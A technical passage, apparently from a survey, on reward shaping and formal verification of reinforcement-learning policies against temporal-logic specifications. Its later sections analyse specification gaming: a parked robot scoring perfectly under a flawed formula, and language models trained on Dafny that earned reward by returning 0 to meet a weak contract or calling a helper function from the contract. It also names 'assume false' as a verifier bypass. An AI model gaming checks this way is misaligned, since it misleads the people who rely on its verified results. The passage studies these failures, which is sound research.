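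They argue that the negative sign encourages the agent to move towards completing the task. Their example suggests otherwise, since fetching the coffee earns 0 while wandering about without it earns 0.09. By Wiewiora's result, an untrained robot with Φ = −v starts with an estimate of −1 for every action while it carries the package. The first collision raises the estimate for that action towards 0, so the robot favours it until the estimates for other actions catch up. With Φ = v, every estimate starts at 1, and a collision immediately lowers the estimate for that action. The sign changes how the robot learns but not which policy is best. Li and colleagues, and Parac, Ardon and colleagues, build on the same value iteration but use the positive sign.

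Camacho and colleagues averaged 30 runs per environment and found that shaping sped up learning considerably in two grid worlds. It did not help in the third environment, where the agent steers among moving balls and learns with a neural network. They call this result counter-intuitive and do not explain it. They did not test shaping with the opposite sign.

In the delivery task, machine-based potentials give the learner very little guidance, whichever sign they have. The machine has only one open state, so Φ is the same everywhere in the warehouse until the run ends, and a step towards the drop-off point earns no more than a step away from it. The method is more useful for tasks with several stages, because the potential can change from one stage to the next.

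### Measuring progress towards the next transition

To give the learner the direction it lacks, Li and colleagues train a network on their recorded runs. For every proposition and its negation, the network estimates the discounted reward for reaching a state where that proposition or negation is true. If the robot can reach the drop-off point in k steps with certainty, the estimate for d is gammaᵏ, so it is about 0.82 at the start of the long aisle and 0.90 halfway along.

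A transition can depend on several propositions at once. For "and", Li and colleagues take the smallest of the estimates, and for "or" the largest. Their grid has five propositions, which allow more than four billion logically different conditions, but ten estimates are enough to cover them all. The potential of being at position s in machine state u is then

the largest value of P(s) · (r + gamma · v(u′)) over all transitions from u to another state u′,

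where P(s) is the combined estimate for the transition's condition, r its reward, and v(u′) the value of the next machine state. They compute v with a much smaller discount factor, since one machine transition can take many steps in the environment.

In the delivery machine, this potential is the estimate for d. If the estimate is exact, a step along the aisle towards the drop-off point gives a reward of 0.99 · 0.99¹⁹ − 0.99²⁰ = 0. Standing still at the start of the long aisle gives about −0.008, and a collision there gives about −0.82. The robot now gets feedback on every move instead of once per delivery.

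The average returns in Li and colleagues' experiments show how much this can matter:

| Task | No shaping | Machine state only | Machine state and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit red, blue and green in order, avoiding triangles | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Robot arm: lift the red box and hold it | 0 | 0 | 1,538 |
| Robot arm: reveal the green box and lift it | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

On the grid, an agent finds the coloured objects by chance, so knowing the stage of the task is nearly enough guidance. But a robot arm moving at random almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box, so the machine state hardly ever changes.

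In these results, however, Li and colleagues left out the discount and used a multiple of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the extra reward, because it worked much better in all their tests. They acknowledge that this gives up some theoretical guarantees. Without the discount, the extra reward can change which behavior is best. Suppose the potential is 0.99 one step before the drop-off point and 0 after delivery, and the engineer doubles the extra reward. Delivering now earns 1 − 2 · 0.99 = −0.98, whereas standing still earns 0 forever, so the robot should never deliver. With the discount, standing still loses about 0.02 per step, or 1.98 in total after discounting, and delivering is again better by 1. Their experiments don't seem to have run into this problem, but the proof no longer rules it out.

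### When the minimum is too optimistic

The rules for "and" and "or" are approximations, and Li and colleagues show which way each one errs. The maximum, used for "or", never overestimates, because reaching "red or triangle" is at least as easy as reaching either one alone. But it can be far too low. For example, "drawer open or drawer not open" is true immediately, although either half alone may take a long time to reach.

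The minimum never underestimates the true value, but it can overestimate it. Suppose the agent has to reach a red triangle, and a red circle and a blue triangle are each two steps away in opposite directions. The estimates for "red" and "triangle" are both 0.98, and so is their minimum. If the nearest red triangle is ten steps away, the true value is 0.90, and if there is none, it is 0. The two estimates are not enough to tell these cases apart.

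The formula also assumes that no other transition occurs first. In a warehouse where a collision only scrapes the robot, the estimate for reaching the drop-off point would be the same whether the collision risk in the short aisle was 10% or 50%.

On the grid, Parac, Ardon and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate progress and combined its answers in the same way. Learning was faster with shaping by machine state than with the machine's reward alone. Adding progress estimates could speed up the early stages further, but not on the two tasks with ordering or safety constraints ("six objects" and "avoid triangles"). They attribute this to the minimum, which overestimates progress and occasionally produces a misleading reward. On a simpler task, the vision-language model's errors also lowered the final success rate.

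Across all 12 of their tasks, adding progress estimates lowered the average success rate on seven, raised it on one and left four unchanged. Most of the differences are within the variation between training runs, and Parac and colleagues reasonably conclude that there was no substantial effect. Still, Ng and colleagues proved only that the optimal policy stays the same whichever potential is used, so a learner with limited data and a neural network may do better with some potentials than with others.

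### Paying for the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) compares measured quantities with thresholds, so it can give graded feedback without any learned estimates. A run's robustness score is the margin by which the run meets or misses the formula. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) defines the score for a statement f > b as f − b. In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), "not" reverses the sign of the score, "and" takes the minimum and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum.

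Suppose the robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from people and eventually get within 0.3 metres of the drop-off point. Over three steps, it measures these distances in metres:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest person | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | smallest margin: 0.1 |
| Distance to the drop-off point | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | largest margin: 0.2 |

The whole run scores 0.1, the smaller of the two. Stopping after the second step would have scored −1.7, better than the −3.7 for stopping after the first, so a learner can tell a near miss from no attempt.

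The score is defined for a whole run, but a learner needs rewards during the run. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* therefore uses the run so far to compute an interval that must contain the final score. After step 2, the final score for keeping clear of people can be at most 0.1, though a later near-collision could still make it negative.

A positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. But maximising the average score is not the same as maximising the satisfaction probability. Compare two policies:

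| | Margin | Average score | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | always 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bold policy | 1.0 in 80% of runs, −0.5 in 20% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The learner picks the bold policy, which fails one run in five. A verifier that requires a success probability of at least 0.95 rejects that policy but would accept the cautious one. Capping the score at 0.1 fixes this example, since the bold policy then averages −0.02. In general, a cap works if some policy reaches it on every run, but the engineer usually does not know in advance whether one does.

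The average margin gives a lower bound on the probability of success. Failed runs contribute at most zero, so if no margin can exceed 1, an average of 0.7 means that at least 70% of runs succeed. The bound is weak, though, and is only 10% for the cautious policy.

The score also depends on units. If the engineer writes the distance to people in centimetres and leaves the rest in metres, the margin of 0.1 becomes 10, and the run's score rises to 0.2. The same runs still satisfy the formula, but the robot now gains nothing from keeping a bit further away from people. Choosing the scale of each statement is another version of choosing reward weights by hand.

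Recent methods mostly aim to make STL tasks easier to learn. *TGPO* (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization, 2025) splits the formula into parts and samples values for the time variables, which are the times when those parts must be met. For "deliver within 15 steps and be back in the dock within 40", one sample might be a delivery at step 12 and a return at step 35. It also adds information to the state so that the policy can follow the task. *TGPO* reports much better results than earlier methods across several robot environments, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. It may also struggle with formulas that contain "or" and with tasks that repeat forever, and it was tested with at most five time variables.

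*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines STL with automata. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) bases its reward on a "spatiotemporal tube", a time-varying region that the robot should stay inside.

An engineer can also give the learner graded feedback without changing the task by using the robustness score of the run so far as a potential, set to zero at the end of the run. The actual reward still depends only on whether the run satisfies the formula. The state then has to include whatever the score depends on, such as the smallest clearance so far.

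### Rewriting the specification in more detail

Sometimes the specification itself gives the learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that makes a specification more detailed when learning fails. It works with SpectRL, a language for finite tasks in which the until reading would be written "achieve *delivered* ensuring *no collision*". Such parts can be combined in sequence or as alternatives.

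A SpectRL specification corresponds to a graph. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is the task of getting from one region to the next while staying within a safe set. A learning algorithm trains a separate policy for every edge. If a policy succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec looks at sample runs and tries four changes, from the mildest to the most drastic:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs have reached, and removes from the safe set the area where failed runs ended.
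2. It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It narrows the starting region to the side from which runs tend to succeed.
4. It adds a detour through another node of the graph.

AutoSpec keeps the first change that lifts the success rate above the threshold, then retrains. In the warehouse, if failed trips end at a blind corner in the short aisle, AutoSpec might mark that corner as unsafe, which would leave the robot with the long aisle. Ambadkar and colleagues tested a very similar case, a building with nine rooms where the shortest path led through a narrow, dangerous passage. Once AutoSpec had marked the passage as unsafe, the agent took a longer and wider route, and the success rate rose from 30% to 75%.

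In a larger test with 100 rooms and several alternative routes, the success rate rose from almost zero to about 60%. With a randomised layout, it rose from about 20% to 60%, and training took 390 seconds instead of 240. These are clear gains, although 60% is still far below the 99% threshold that Ambadkar and colleagues had set. AutoSpec brought no improvement with a different learning algorithm, which spread its exploration across all edges at once, because three edges never produced a successful run and so gave it no examples to work from. It therefore helps only a learner that already succeeds some of the time.

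Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that meets the refined specification also meets the original. The probability of meeting the refined specification is therefore a lower bound on the probability of meeting the original. If a verifier finds a 0.96 probability that the robot delivers while avoiding both collisions and the blind corner, the probability that it meets the original specification, (not c) U d, is at least 0.96.

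The refined specification may forbid runs that satisfy the original. AutoSpec marks the failure region as the smallest convex shape around the failed states. If robots hit the shelves on both sides of an aisle, this shape also covers the safe lane in the middle. The best policy for the refined specification can therefore be worse than the best policy for the original. AutoSpec also doesn't always find a useful refinement. Ambadkar and colleagues note that no method can guarantee both finding a useful refinement and ensuring that every run that satisfies the refinement also satisfies the original, because the underlying problem is undecidable in general.

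The third change needs particular care. In one test, the starting region included places from which the goal was unreachable, and narrowing it raised the success rate from 40% to 80%. If an earlier policy can steer the robot to a better starting place, the improvement is real. But if the robot can still start in one of the excluded places, it will still fail from there, and the 80% figure omits those runs. A verifier should include all the original starting states.

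### Which formula the verifier should check

With potential-based shaping, including progress estimates, the verifier can keep the original formula and ignore the potentials. A bad potential can waste training time, but it cannot change which policy is best as long as the engineer keeps the discount and sets terminal potentials to zero. Shaping is therefore the safest place to use guesses from a neural network or a language model.

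With a refined specification, the verifier can check either the refined version or the original. A policy that passes the refined version also satisfies the original, but one that fails it may still satisfy the original, so the original is the better choice if the model checker can handle it. When robustness is the reward, the verifier can still check the original formula, but there is no reason to expect the policy to pass, since the learner was trained to increase the average margin.

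## Verifying the learned policy against the same specification

After training, a verifier can work out how often the learned policy satisfies the formula. It needs the policy, a model of the environment, the labelling function and the formula. Depending on the model, it returns the satisfaction probability, a bound such as "at least 0.97", or a counterexample that shows how the policy fails.

Under the strict test, a single run with a collision is a counterexample. Refuting the claim that the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95 requires a set of failing runs with a combined probability above 0.05, since even a good policy has some failing runs. If every step in the short aisle has the same collision risk, the runs that end in a collision at step 1, 2 or 3 are enough, because their combined probability is 0.061.

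### Solving for the probability

A fixed policy leaves no choices open, so the product of the warehouse and the delivery machine moves from state to state at random. Let x(s, u) be the probability that a run starting in the product state (s, u) ever reaches *delivered*. Three rules determine it:

- x(s, u) = 1 if u is *delivered*.
- x(s, u) = 0 if no run from (s, u) can reach *delivered*.
- Otherwise, x(s, u) = the sum of π(a | s, u) · p(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, u′) over all actions a and next states s′.

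Here π(a | s, u) is the probability that the policy chooses a, and u′ is the machine's next state.

If every step in the short aisle carries equal risk, the total risk of 10% works out to 2.09% per step. One step before the drop-off point, the third rule gives x = 0.9791 · 1 + 0.0209 · 0 = 0.979. Each step further back multiplies this by 0.9791, giving 0.959, 0.939, 0.919 and, at the dock, 0.90. In the long aisle, the risk per step is about 0.05%, and the same calculation over twenty steps gives 0.99. A policy that takes the short aisle on 40% of its trips has a value of 0.4 · 0.90 + 0.6 · 0.99 = 0.954, just above the required 0.95.

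The second rule covers cases like the robot that never leaves its dock. For this robot, the third rule alone gives the equation x = x, which every number satisfies. A model checker therefore first searches the possible transitions for states that cannot lead to *delivered* and sets their values to 0.

The always reading concerns endless runs, but the program can reduce it to the same equations. Under a fixed policy, every run of a finite product ends up in a closed group of states that it never leaves, and it visits each state in the group again and again. The program finds the closed groups that contain an accepting state and computes the probability of reaching one. If the robot parks safely after its delivery, the results are again 0.90 and 0.99. If it keeps driving back and forth along either aisle, the only closed group is *collided*, and the probability is 0.

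### Which automaton the verifier should use

The check has to run on the product because the policy reads the machine's state. In a model that records only positions, the verifier could not determine the policy's next action.

The easiest option is to reuse the machine from training, but the verifier then checks the policy against the machine and not against the formula. Suppose a collision only scrapes the robot, and a faulty transition keeps the machine in *carrying* afterwards. Every trip now ends in *delivered*, and a verifier that reuses this machine computes a probability of 1 for both aisles. A verifier that compiles (not c) U d with its own tool computes 0.90 and 0.99. This second verifier still has to include the learner's machine, because the policy uses it as memory. The two-aisle warehouse has 26 states and each automaton has three, so there are at most 26 · 3 · 3 = 234 combinations.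 Larger tasks produce more.

Using a separate automaton for verification also helps with formulas such as F G not c ("from some point on, there are no more collisions"), for which the learner may use a limit-deterministic automaton and choose when to jump to its accepting part. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, prove that the probability of acceptance in the product with such an automaton is never higher than the true satisfaction probability. It can be much lower. If a robot eventually stops colliding on 99% of its runs but its policy never makes the jump, the acceptance probability is 0 and the true satisfaction probability is 0.99. A verifier that builds a deterministic automaton, such as a Rabin automaton, gets 0.99 because acceptance doesn't depend on the policy choosing to jump.

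### A known model, or only a simulator

If the engineer knows the states and transition probabilities, a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm can build the product and solve the equations. For a neural policy, a program first has to query the network in every product state that the policy can reach. The answer is exact up to rounding and accounts for rare events that never occurred in training, but the number of states limits which problems the checker can handle.

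Often the engineer has only a simulator. The verifier can then run the policy many times, use the automaton to classify each run, and report the share of successes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true probability. To be within epsilon of it with a confidence of 1 − delta, the number of independent runs N has to satisfy

N ≥ ln(2 / delta) / (2 · epsilon²).

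Keeping the error within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes ln(40) / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The number is the same whether the warehouse has 26 states or 26 billion, which is the main advantage of sampling. But reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many runs.

An engineer who needs only a lower bound can use fewer runs. With 3,745 runs, the true probability is at least the observed share minus 0.02, again at 95% confidence. The long aisle will almost certainly give an observed share above 0.97, which is enough to meet the required 0.95. The bound holds only if the engineer fixes the policy first and then tests it on new runs. Amir and colleagues tested 780 networks with a different kind of verifier. An engineer who tested that many by sampling and picked the best would need 51,741 runs per network to keep the same error and confidence for all of them at once.

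Sampling works poorly for very rare events. After 299 runs without a collision, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the risk per run is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a collision.

No simulation run can confirm "never a collision", because every run has to stop at some point. Suppose a parked robot has a collision risk of one in 100,000 per step, and each run stops after 1,000 steps. About 99% of runs will be free of collisions, so an engineer who simulates 18,445 runs will estimate the probability at 0.99 with an error of 0.01. But the true probability of never having a collision is 0, because the engineer has measured only the probability of no collision within 1,000 steps. The until reading has a milder version of this problem. Runs that reach the cap with neither a delivery nor a collision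 are undecided, but the engineer can count them as failures and still get a valid lower bound on the probability of success.

### LCRL

*LCRL* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022) describes a software tool in which a single LTL formula defines both the reward and the guarantee. The user supplies a simulator, a labelling function and a limit-deterministic automaton for the formula. LCRL runs the automaton alongside the simulator and gives a reward when the run reaches one of the automaton's accepting sets. It then stops rewarding that set until the run has visited the others, so the agent cannot get more reward by returning to the easiest one.

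The guarantee rests on a theorem that the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. For small environments, Q-learning finds that policy under the usual conditions. With neural networks, Hasanbeig and colleagues claim this only in the limit of unlimited training. The result is also worth checking because Shao and Kwiatkowska found an environment in which Hasanbeig and colleagues' reward did not lead to the best policy.

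In their experiments, Hasanbeig and colleagues compared the learner's own estimate of the highest satisfaction probability with the value from PRISM. These are some of the 27 tasks, with averages over ten training runs:

| Task | States | LCRL's estimate | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid: four regions in order | 1,600 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Frozen lake: reach a goal | 1,600 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Frozen lake: four regions in order | 400 | 0.735 | 0.972 |
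| Frozen lake: four regions in order | 1,600 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Pac-Man, small | 729,000 | 0.290 | timed out |
| Pac-Man, large | 4,251,000 | 0.282 | timed out |

On most of the 20 tasks that PRISM could solve, the estimates are close. The estimate of 0.735 has a standard error of 0.235, so some training runs evidently went badly wrong. In the Pac-Man tasks, the agent has to collect two pieces of food without meeting a ghost. Ordinary Q-learning found no policy that did this, so 0.29 is progress, but nobody knows how much better the best policy would be. The larger version took 180,000 episodes and more than two and a half days on an ordinary computer.

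Both numbers are for the best achievable policy, so neither verifies the policy that LCRL produced. Hasanbeig and colleagues tested learned policies by simulation. For one frozen-lake task, they tried 25 combinations of discount factor and learning rate, trained ten policies for each, and ran every policy 100 times. On average, 95.7% of the runs satisfied the formula, compared with a best possible 99.8%. This is good evidence that the method works without carefully chosen settings. For any single policy, however, 100 runs leave a margin of error of almost 0.14 at 95% confidence. They list a link to PRISM and Storm as future work. For the tasks that PRISM could already solve, checking the learned policy would have been the easier calculation, because it requires no search for the best action.

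LCRL also shows why a verifier should compile the formula itself. Users have to write the automaton's transitions by hand, and the paper prints the code for a task in which the agent must reach either of two goals, stay there, and always avoid unsafe areas. One line names the two possible jumps epsilon_0 and epsilon_1, but the transition code uses epsilon_1 and epsilon_2. If a user copied this code, the automaton would have no jump to the branch for the second goal, so an agent that settled at that goal would never earn a reward. A verifier using the same automaton would count those runs as failures, although they satisfy the formula.

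### A learned world model

A world model makes it possible to use a model checker when only a simulator is available. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021), Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez train a compact model together with a simplified policy that runs on it. The training objective favours compact states that are enough to reproduce the agent's observations, rewards and actions, and penalises the model if the compact state it predicts differs from the one that the next observation leads to. They followed this with *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* in 2023. Delgrange cites both papers as evidence that world models can have a measurable abstraction error.

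That error has two parts, which Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, call the reward loss and the transition loss. The reward loss is the average gap between real and predicted rewards. The transition loss is the average distance between the real and predicted probabilities for the next state. If the model has finitely many states, this distance is the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any event.

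For the until reading, the transition loss translates directly into an error for the verdict:

error in the satisfaction probability ≤ average number of steps per run · transition loss.

The bound holds because the model and the warehouse diverge at each step with probability at most the loss at that step, and these probabilities add up over the run. It assumes that the model never merges states with different labels.

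Suppose a world model leaves out collisions. In the long aisle, its transition loss is only 0.0005, because collisions are that rare, and a model checker computes a satisfaction probability of 1. A run takes about 20 steps, so the error is at most 0.01 and the true probability is at least 0.99. In the short aisle, the loss is 0.0209 and a run takes 4.8 steps on average, so the true probability is at least 0.90. In both cases, the bound is exact.

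The engineer cannot compute the loss, because the real probabilities are unknown. Delgrange and colleagues give an upper limit that needs only samples. For a finite model, this limit is how often a next state drawn from the model differs from the one that actually occurred. It is easy to measure but overstates the error when the environment is random, because two draws from the same distribution can differ, as two fair coins do half the time. Even a perfect model of the long aisle would have a measured loss of about 0.001, which gives a certified probability of 0.97. For the short aisle, the certified probability would be only about 0.70, when the true value is 0.90. Sampling also adds a statistical error.

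The losses are also averages over the states that the current policy visits. If the policy changes, the engineer has to measure them again.

### Certificates for known dynamics

Equations for single states don't work if the state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed, because there are infinitely many states. If the engineer knows the dynamics, meaning the formula for the next state and the distribution of the random disturbances, a certificate can replace the equations. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses one for reach-avoid tasks, where a neural policy has to reach a target without entering an unsafe region first. This is the strict version of the until reading, which also forbids a collision at the moment of delivery.

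The certificate is a function V that assigns every state a number of at least zero. To prove that the task succeeds with a probability of at least rho, V has to meet three conditions:

1. It is at most 1 in every initial state.
2. It is at least 1 / (1 − rho) in every unsafe state.
3. In all other states outside the target, its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at every step, as long as it is below 1 / (1 − rho).

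V falls on average, but on a run that ends in a collision it must rise from at most 1 to at least 1 / (1 − rho). The probability of such a run is therefore at most 1 − rho.

For a rho of 0.95, V has to be at least 20 at a collision. In the long aisle, V can be 20 times the remaining collision risk plus 0.01 for every remaining step. At the dock, the risk is 0.01 and 20 steps remain, so V is 20 · 0.01 + 20 · 0.01 = 0.4. This is below 1, and all three conditions hold. In the short aisle, the risk term alone is 20 · 0.10 = 2, which is above 1, so there is no certificate for 0.95.

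Badings and colleagues represent V as a neural network and train it in a loop between a learner, which proposes a V, and a verifier, which tests the conditions at the points of a grid. To cover the states between the points, the verifier uses an upper limit on how steeply V and the policy can change. Where a condition fails, the verifier either refines the grid or sends the point back to the learner as a counterexample. The learner then adjusts both V and the policy. The final certificate therefore applies to the adjusted policy, which may differ from the one reinforcement learning produced.

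High probabilities used to be out of reach because they make V steep. For a rho of 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million, and the grid has to be correspondingly fine. Badings and colleagues use the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, and compute a tighter limit on the steepness of the networks. They tested this on tasks with two state variables, using ten training runs each and a limit of 30 minutes:

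| Task | Highest probability with the older method | Time for 99.9999% with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 80% | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 137 seconds |

Despite these gains, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and four need 100 million. With three variables, the method still certified one task up to 99.9999%, but another only up to 99.99%. With four, it certified up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. If the search fails, the engineer doesn't know whether the policy is unsafe or the program just didn't find a certificate.

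Badings and colleagues also started from policies trained on ordinary rewards with four standard algorithms. More training tended to make verification slightly slower. They suggest that the policies may have been over-trained for the reward, which may not fully capture the reach-avoid task.

Henzinger and colleagues extend certificates to all omega-regular specifications. They define the certificate on the product of the system and a limit-deterministic automaton, so it can also cover the always reading. Earlier certificates for this class could only prove that a formula holds with probability 1, which neither aisle achieves. Henzinger and colleagues claim to be the first to handle other probabilities. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), which appeared a month earlier, makes the same claim and computes upper as well as lower bounds. Both methods search for certificates that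 are polynomials instead of neural networks. Henzinger and colleagues' method requires the dynamics and the controller to be expressible as polynomial inequalities, and they tested it on random walks, so it is not yet suited to checking a typical neural policy.

Unlike a probability from a model checker, a certificate provides a short proof that anyone can recheck without trusting the program that found it, because the three conditions concern only one step at a time.

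### Checking while the policy is still changing

All these checks can also run during training. For example, a shield is a program that blocks risky actions before the robot takes them. If the model is known, the shield computes, for each action, the highest probability of satisfying the specification that the robot can still achieve afterwards. If the required probability is 0.95, the shield blocks the short aisle at the dock, so the robot never learns from a collision there. Delgrange objects that shields need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety and certificates need fully known dynamics, and that an agent in an open environment has neither.

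*Deep SPI* instead extends safe policy improvement, which guards against accepting a worse policy, to world models that the agent learns during training. Earlier methods needed enough data on every combination of state and action, which is impossible when the input is a camera image. Delgrange and colleagues replace this requirement with a limit on how much the policy can change in one update.

In their example of what goes wrong without a limit, an agent's compact model merges two situations that look alike. A bold action earns 2 in the common situation and loses 20 in the other, which occurs one time in ten. An agent that has tried the bold action only in the common situation may switch to it everywhere and lose 0.2 on average. The merged model was good enough for the old policy, which rarely chose the bold action, but not for the new one.

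The limit applies to the ratio between the new and the old probability of each action. This ratio has to stay between 2 − C and C, for a constant C below 1/gamma. Delgrange and colleagues then prove that

real improvement ≥ improvement predicted by the world model − zeta,

where zeta grows with the reward loss, the transition loss and the average length of an episode. All three are measured under the old policy, so the agent can assess an update before it tries the new policy.

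The conditions are severe when gamma is close to 1. At a gamma of 0.99, C has to be below 1.0101, so an update can change the probability of an action by only about 1% of its current value. A robot that chooses between the aisles at random needs at least 386 updates before it takes the short one on only 1% of trips. The world model also has to be very accurate. Suppose episodes last 20 steps, rewards are at most 1 and perfectly predicted, and the model has finitely many states. With a ratio of 1.005, zeta stays below 0.01 only if the transition loss is below about one in 120 million. The model has to represent collisions in the long aisle, which happen at one step in 2,000. A lower gamma relaxes both conditions, but at 0.9 the delivery machine's return is higher for the short aisle (0.53) than for the long one (0.12).

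The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what training should keep small than for producing certificates. The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, does not strictly enforce the limit. It builds on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that removes the incentive for large changes to the policy. Delgrange and colleagues include the model's losses in the same objective so that improving the model does not change the policy too much either.

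In a small maze like the example above, PPO merged the two lookalike cells and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and reached about 8. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO and a version of PPO with the same model losses but no limit on their effect. Its world models also predicted transitions more accurately.

In these tests, the agent learned its policy from real experience and used the world model only to improve its representation of the game. Delgrange and colleagues also tried DreamSPI, a variant that learns the policy from imagined runs in the world model, the case the theorem on safe improvement addresses. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below that of the baselines. They attribute this to a shortage of data, because the agent may train its model only on experience from the current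 policy and has to discard the rest.

The guarantee also applies to the discounted return, not to the formula. At a gamma of 0.99, switching from the long aisle to the short one therefore counts as a safe improvement, even though it lowers the probability of satisfying the formula. To prevent this, a program would have to run a model checker on the world model at every update and reject the update if the satisfaction probability minus the abstraction error fell below 0.95. Delgrange and colleagues mention formal methods such as shielding as a direction for future work.

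## Errors that the learner and the verifier share

Deriving the reward and the property from one formula keeps them consistent. The main objection to this shared specification is that any mistake in the formula affects both. The learner then optimises the wrong task, and the verifier confirms that the policy performs that task well. If an engineer had written the reward and the property separately, a mistake in one could have shown up as a disagreement with the other.

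### How a parked robot gets a perfect score

Suppose the translation of "deliver the package while avoiding collisions" drops "deliver" and leaves only G not c. A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies this formula with probability 1, compared with 0.99 for the long aisle and 0.90 for the short one. Staying in the dock is therefore the best policy under this formula, and a perfect learner will find it.

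The outcome depends on which of the two descriptions contains the mistake:

| Where "deliver" is missing | What the robot learns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Take the long aisle | 0.99 |
| Only in the reward | Stay in the dock | 0 |
| Only in the property | Take the long aisle | 0.99 |
| In both | Stay in the dock | 1.0 |

If only the reward is wrong, the verdict of 0 alerts the engineer. If only the property is wrong, nobody notices, but the robot still delivers. A shared formula rules out both cases but still allows the last one, in which the reward and the property are both wrong and a useless robot gets the highest verdict in the table.

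A formula can also mention delivery without requiring it. An engineer might write (F d) implies (G not c), meaning "if the robot ever delivers, it never collides". Every run without a delivery satisfies this formula, including one that ends in a crash. In the two-aisle example, a collision leaves the package undelivered, so both aisles and the dock get a probability of 1. The learner then gets no signal for choosing among them.

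### The given and the intended specification

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis on training language models to write verified programs, distinguishes the given specification, which the verifier receives, from the intended one, which describes the task the person had in mind. A successful proof shows that a program meets the given specification, but this implies nothing about the intended one unless the two are suitably related.

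If the given formula is at least as strict as the intended one, its satisfaction probability is a lower bound on the intended formula's probability, as with AutoSpec's refined specifications. If the given formula is weaker, its probability is only an upper bound. For example, G not c is weaker than the always reading, (F d) and (G not c), so the verifier can return 1.0 for a policy under which d never holds, when the true probability is 0.

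A weak formula does more harm in training than in a final check. The long-aisle policy gets 0.99 under both G not c and the always reading, so a verifier using the weak formula would judge it correctly. The two formulas give different results for robots that avoid collisions without delivering, and training on G not c leads the learner to those robots.

### Programs that exploit a weak contract

The best evidence comes from language models trained against program verifiers. Dafny is a programming language in which each method has a contract, made up of a precondition that defines which inputs are allowed and a postcondition that defines what must be true of the result. The Dafny verifier tries to prove that the code meets its contract for every allowed input. The contract serves as the formula, since it determines both the reward and the final verdict.

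Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming tasks with English descriptions and Dafny contracts. The model wrote eight programs for each task. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It received no reward if it changed the contract or bypassed the verifier with a statement such as "assume false".

On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 and ended at 0.539. Tan's summary gives the final figure as 53.9%, but that figure includes partial rewards for compiling, so the share of verified programs was between 49% and 54%.

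Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks and found two ways to earn reward without solving the problem. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, so the model wrote a program that always returned 0. In a task about the area of a farm, the contract contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program just called that function.

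Only the first of these resembles the parked robot. The farm program would satisfy a user because it returns the right answer, although it shows little about the model's ability to write programs. The Cowbell program is useless, yet it passes all of Tan's checks against cheating because the model did not change the contract. Those checks protect the specification from tampering but cannot detect that it was wrong from the start.

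Five tasks show that this happens but not how often, so the share of the 53.9% that came from weak contracts is unknown. To remedy the problem, Tan filtered the tasks by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one for difficulty, how well the contract matched the English, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection, 1,149 passed, but only 196 of the 677 from Tan's original source did.

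In a new training run on the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward reached 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the drop from 0.539 does not measure how much the first model had exploited weak contracts. Tan points out that weak contracts had supplied much of the easy learning signal, which the filter took away. With this training method, the model learns from a group of eight programs only if their rewards differ. If every attempt has a 50% chance of verifying, 99% of groups contain both successes and failures, but at a 1% chance only about 8% do.

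In a third run, Tan used a 30-billion-parameter model, allowed it four attempts per task, and showed it the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The model, the reward and the number of attempts had all changed, so this run does not show that the error messages caused the improvement. In the logged validation runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt.

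### Specifications written to pass

Tan's model could not change the contract. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the opposite task, writing the specification for a finished Dafny program. At first, the models earned reward if the result compiled and if the verifier could prove that the program met the specification.

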